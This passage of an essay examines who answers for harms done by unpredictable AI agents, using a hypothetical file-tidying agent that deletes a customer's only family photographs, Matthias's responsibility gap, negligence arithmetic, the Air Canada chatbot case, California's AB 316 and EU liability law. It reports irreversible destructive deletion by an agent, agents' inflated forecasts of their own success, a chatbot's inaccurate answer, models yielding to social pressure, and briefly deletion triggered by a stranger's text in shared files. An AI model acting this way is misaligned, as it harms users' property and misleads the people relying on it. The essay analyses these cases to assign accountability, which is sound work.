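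A survey in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed. For forecasting, the accuracy of a model's predictions about itself matters more than whether it really introspects. It also matters whether the model can see its prediction when it acts. The questions in *Looking Inward* were hypothetical, but a prediction that stays in an agent's context becomes one of its inputs, and the agent might then act to confirm it or do the opposite.

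So far, agents have been poor at forecasting their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information. A forecast of their success rate based on past results could have been more accurate than the agents' own.

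## Who answers for a decision that nobody could predict

Developers can estimate how often an AI agent will misbehave, but they usually can't tell which of its actions will do harm. Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies people's files. A customer, Rosa, asks it to remove duplicates, and it deletes the only copy of her family photographs. Nobody at the company expected the deletion, and Rosa pays a specialist $2,000 to recover the photographs.

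Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame for the deletion, legal liability concerns who has to compensate Rosa, and accountability, as used here, is a duty to explain what happened and put it right. All three often fall on the same person, but not always. An employer may have to pay for the mistakes of an employee it chose and trained well, and a new manager may owe customers an explanation for something that happened before they took the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that more complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible.

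### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, written or implied, let users know how a product will behave, and so transfer control of it from the maker to the user.

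Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer never programmed that behaviour, because the system has changed its own settings since it started work. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias's argument is roughly this:

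1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore they are not responsible for what it does there.

If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

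He sets determinism aside because he thinks the practical problem is the same whether or not it is true. The argument depends only on ignorance and a lack of control, so it would hold even if the lift system were completely deterministic.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The first premise is plausible if it means that people must have some idea of the harm they are risking, but much less so if it means that they must foresee the particular act. The owner of a dog that has already bitten three people can't predict whom it will bite next, but still deserves blame for letting it loose in a playground. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego made a similar comparison in a letter supporting a California bill on AI, pointing out that a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog.

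Some of Matthias's own examples involve foreseeable kinds of harm. In one, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. They couldn't know which healthy patients it would misdiagnose, but they knew there would be some, and they chose that error over the more dangerous one of missing a cancer. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and it runs into a child. The gallop may have surprised everyone, but anyone who sells a moving toy for use around children should expect collisions.

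Matthias considers this kind of foresight in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even when the outcome isn't guaranteed. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but still deserves blame if they do hit someone.

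Matthias's position is stronger when the risk was reasonable. If the cancer program saves many lives and nobody can build a safer one, its programmers may deserve no blame for a false alarm. But that is because the risk was reasonable, not because the false alarm was unpredictable. A surgeon who carefully performs a necessary operation with a well-known 1% risk of death may likewise deserve no blame if the patient dies.

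### Control without prediction

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, people can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned across its weights, so its makers have to test it to find out how it behaves. If it keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date. An agent may also act where its maker can't see it. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its context changes with every message, which also limits what its developer can foresee.

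Prediction is only one means of control, though. The company could have required Rosa's approval before her agent deleted anything, or kept deleted files for 30 days. Neither precaution requires predicting what the agent will do. The company's managers also chose to release the agent knowing that they couldn't foresee everything it would do.

Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. This is a reasonable defence of the cancer program, which people need precisely where no expert can check its diagnoses. The defence is weaker for Rosa's agent, because a program that tidies files is just as useful if it keeps a copy of what it deletes.

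Another weakness is that Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. He mentions that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so he accepts that a victim can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame. His argument therefore applies at most to blame.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate between fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains. It counts Matthias as a fatalist, although he ends his paper by calling for changes in moral practice and law.

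Daniel Tigard's 2021 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, emphasises corrective responsibility, which is about what people should do from now on. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine's actions because they are morally entangled with it, somewhat as parents may feel obliged to apologise for their child. Other philosophers argue that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, and that a user who lends it permission to act takes on responsibility before it does anything.

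These are good reasons to think someone owes Rosa an explanation and a repair, but weaker reasons to think someone deserves blame. John Danaher calls the remaining problem a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but can't find anyone who deserves it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is about blame. Moral accountability is about explaining oneself to other people, and public accountability is about explaining oneself to the public. Active responsibility is about preventing harm. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability.

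Responsibility can also be hard to assign because too many people contributed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour may depend on the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, text the model has already written, tools, and other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to have any force. It also describes a hypothetical case in which people keep relying on an AI after its owner has gone. If the company that sold Rosa's agent had dissolved while the software kept running, she might have nobody to claim against, even if the agent were perfectly predictable.

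### One deletion, three kinds of unpredictability

Suppose the deletion was determined, but nobody had predicted it. The agent's weights happen to make it treat any folder last changed on 29 February as damaged, and the company never tested that date. Anyone who had run the agent on a copy of Rosa's folder would have seen the photographs disappear. This test would work even if there were no shortcut for predicting the agent, because the agent could finish the job on the copy and wait for approval before changing the originals.

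Such a fault is dangerous for an insurer because the risk can be high even after years without a claim. If 5,000 customers have a folder with that date and the agent reaches them all on the same night, the claims come to $10 million. The fault is easy to learn from, though, because engineers can replay the job, find the folder that set off the deletion, correct the fault and replay the job again to check that the photographs are not deleted.

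Now suppose that the agent uses a physical source of random numbers, and each job has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting someone's photographs. Nobody could have known that it would happen to Rosa, but the company could have measured the rate and lowered it, or made deletions reversible. The risk is also straightforward to insure, because an insurer can expect 100,000 jobs to cause about ten deletions, costing $20,000 in total, or 20 cents per job.

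Engineers would learn little from Rosa's case alone if all they knew was that a deletion had occurred. Testing a repair would also take a long time. Since

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05,

they would need about 30,000 jobs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000.

If the deletion was arbitrary, there is no rate to measure. Nobody has shown that any software agent behaves arbitrarily relative to all the facts, but a company faces a similar problem if deletions depend on what strangers write in files they share with Rosa. An attacker might appear tomorrow or never, so the company can't rely much on a good safety record. An insurer could limit what it pays out, or base its price on the highest probability of loss it considers realistic. Engineers could learn from the incident how a stranger's text led to a deletion and prevent that from happening the same way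 again, but they couldn't learn how often to expect other attacks. The company could still have prevented the loss by keeping a copy, whatever the probability of a deletion.

The kind of unpredictability also affects how easily one can show that the company was careless. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

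B < P × L.

In the random case, P × L is 0.0001 × $2,000, or 20 cents per job. If keeping a copy costs five cents, the company was careless not to keep one. If we know only that the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, then P × L is between 2 cents and $2. A one-cent precaution is clearly worth taking, but people could reasonably disagree about a five-cent one unless they agree to plan for the worst case.

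None of this changes who was able to keep a copy of the photographs. The company could have done so in all three cases.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

List holds that an agent has free will if it has goals, alternatives and control over its actions. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that agents built on language models meet these conditions. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Such agents set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust the plans in response to what happens. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to assume that they meet List's conditions.

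He calls this functional free will. It does not require consciousness or what he calls physical free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter chains of physical causes. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he adds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The article still suggests that responsibility may move from developers to the agents.

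*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) uses moral dilemmas to test language models for a compatibilist form of free will. Porter gave the models new information, such as a personal relationship with someone in the story, or put them under social pressure. Porter reports that they adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies, and treats this as evidence that they respond to reasons. The tests used a temperature of zero to make the models deterministic, although batch effects can still change the output. A more serious problem is that a model that changes its answer under pressure may have recognised a good reason or may just be agreeing with the user. To tell which, one would have to check whether bad reasons change its answer less often than good ones.

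Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible. In Keshet's view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A thermometer showing 22°C gives information only to people who can interpret it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one. Keshet compares language models to the thermometer because they reproduce statistical patterns in text and neither endorse nor disown what they write. Keshet therefore concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

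Keshet argues that choosing tokens at random makes a model's output vary but does not make the model its author. This seems right, and it matches the luck objection to undetermined human choices. But it does not show that models lack agency, because anyone can turn the sampling off, and compatibilists never thought freedom depended on chance. Keshet accepts that compatibilism may be correct, but replies that models do not recognise reasons as reasons.

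This reply needs more support than Keshet gives it. A statistical description of a model doesn't obviously rule out a description in terms of reasons, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't show that they have no reasons. The paper also describes training as predicting the next token of existing text, without any sampling, but that is now only part of the process. Developers also have models produce their own answers and reward the successful ones. This doesn't prove that models understand reasons, but an argument based on how they learn has to account for it.

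Keshet's evidence about commitment is better. A model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. People are inconsistent too, but others can remind them of what they said and ask them to choose. This works with a model only if the earlier conversation is in its context, and even then its choice may not affect its next conversation.

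### Does free will for AI excuse its developers?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for making it too easy to count a machine as free. If any sufficiently complex AI system has free will, it argues, developers can say "the system decided, not us". It proposes three levels instead: functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed goals flexibly. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of one's values, which is impossible, according to the paper, without consciousness and emotions such as guilt. Moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms as well. The paper places all current AI systems at the first level.

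List's view doesn't support this excuse, though companies might well misuse it that way. List says people often consider free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. And even if an agent were responsible, its developer could be too. If a manager gives a known thief the keys to a warehouse, both are to blame for what the thief steals.

Guilt and consciousness also may not matter for every kind of responsibility. A company feels no guilt, but courts can make it pay because it owns assets and people act on its behalf. An AI agent has no bank account or insurance, as the letter from the University of San Diego points out. If the law made only Rosa's agent liable, she would have a claim against something that couldn't pay.

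### An airline's chatbot

A company has already tried a similar excuse. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page on the website, which ruled out such claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the time limit, but could not get a refund.

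In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

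The tribunal didn't ask whether anyone could have predicted the chatbot's answer. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether it was a language model or a simple script. It also doesn't settle whether a company would be liable if it had taken every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still gave a wrong answer. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can decide a case like this under ordinary negligence law, without a theory of machine agency.

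### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

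The trade group TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that it would remove arguments about foreseeability and careful design, and could make companies liable for any harm connected with AI, even if they were not at fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) said in response that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed. But it also quoted an earlier analysis, which said the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably.

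The final text is more favourable to defendants on this point. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on certain defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. Under the law as passed, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company that sold Rosa's agent couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that no careful company would have foreseen this kind of loss. Matthias's problem therefore remains in negligence cases, but only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

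### Liability without fault in the European Union

Under product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised directive holds manufacturers liable on this basis, and Inside Privacy notes that it now covers AI and other software. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so claims in early December 2026 still fall under the older rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws.

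Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In assessing this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The directive also covers the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally, so someone in Rosa's position could claim for family photographs, but a photographer could not claim for a client archive.

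Unpredictability could still help a manufacturer, which can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Showing that the manufacturer itself did not expect the defect is not enough. A company that could have found the fault with 29 February by testing that date could not use this defence.

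The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim against the maker of a complicated product. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rules on access to evidence, and presumptions that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions only with evidence, so they have a reason to keep good records.

### What records let an investigator establish

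In the Air Canada case, Moffatt's screenshot was enough to show what the chatbot had written. The airline relied on its contract terms but did not provide a copy, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so whether a system has to comply yet depends on the current timetable.

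These logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor a system in use. Article 12 does not require them to include the random seeds that an exact replay may need. *AUDITA* therefore examines what records must contain for investigators to work out afterwards which agent caused a harm. Its records include certificates showing what authority people have delegated to an agent, and it focuses on a particular event rather than the whole system.

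Each further kind of record would let an investigator find out more about Rosa's photographs:

| Records available | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's commands | Which command deleted the photographs, and when |
| Also the full context, including instructions and tool replies | Who wrote the text that came before the deletion, and whether Rosa had approved it |
| Also the model version, software and settings | How likely the deletion was in that context, from repeated runs |
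| Also the seed, the hardware and any batch effects | Whether an exact replay produces the same deletion |

Suppose an investigator restores the files, runs the agent 1,000 times from the saved context with a new seed each time, and finds that it deletes the photographs in about 600 runs. When the investigator repeats the test without the company's instruction to free up as much space as possible, the agent deletes them in about 500. The instruction raised the probability of deletion from about 0.5 to about 0.6, so most of the risk was there without it. With a probability this high, a few trial runs on a copy of Rosa's files would very likely have revealed the problem beforehand.

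The seed lets the investigator reproduce the original deletion, which helps to confirm that the records are complete. It doesn't reliably show whether the photographs would have survived without the instruction. Suppose the deletion was a single random choice, with a probability of 0.6 with the instruction and 0.5 without it, and the generator returned 0.55. If the software deletes when the number is below the probability of deletion, it deletes the photographs only with the instruction, so the instruction seems to have made the difference. But the software could instead delete when the number is above 1 minus that probability. The thresholds would then be 0.4 and 0.5, and it would delete the photographs either way. Both methods give the same probabilities, so the result depends on a programming choice that nobody made with Rosa's case in mind.

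A replay also can't show what the company knew before it released the agent. For that, an investigator needs the company's test results, earlier complaints about lost files, and any record of why it decided not to keep copies.
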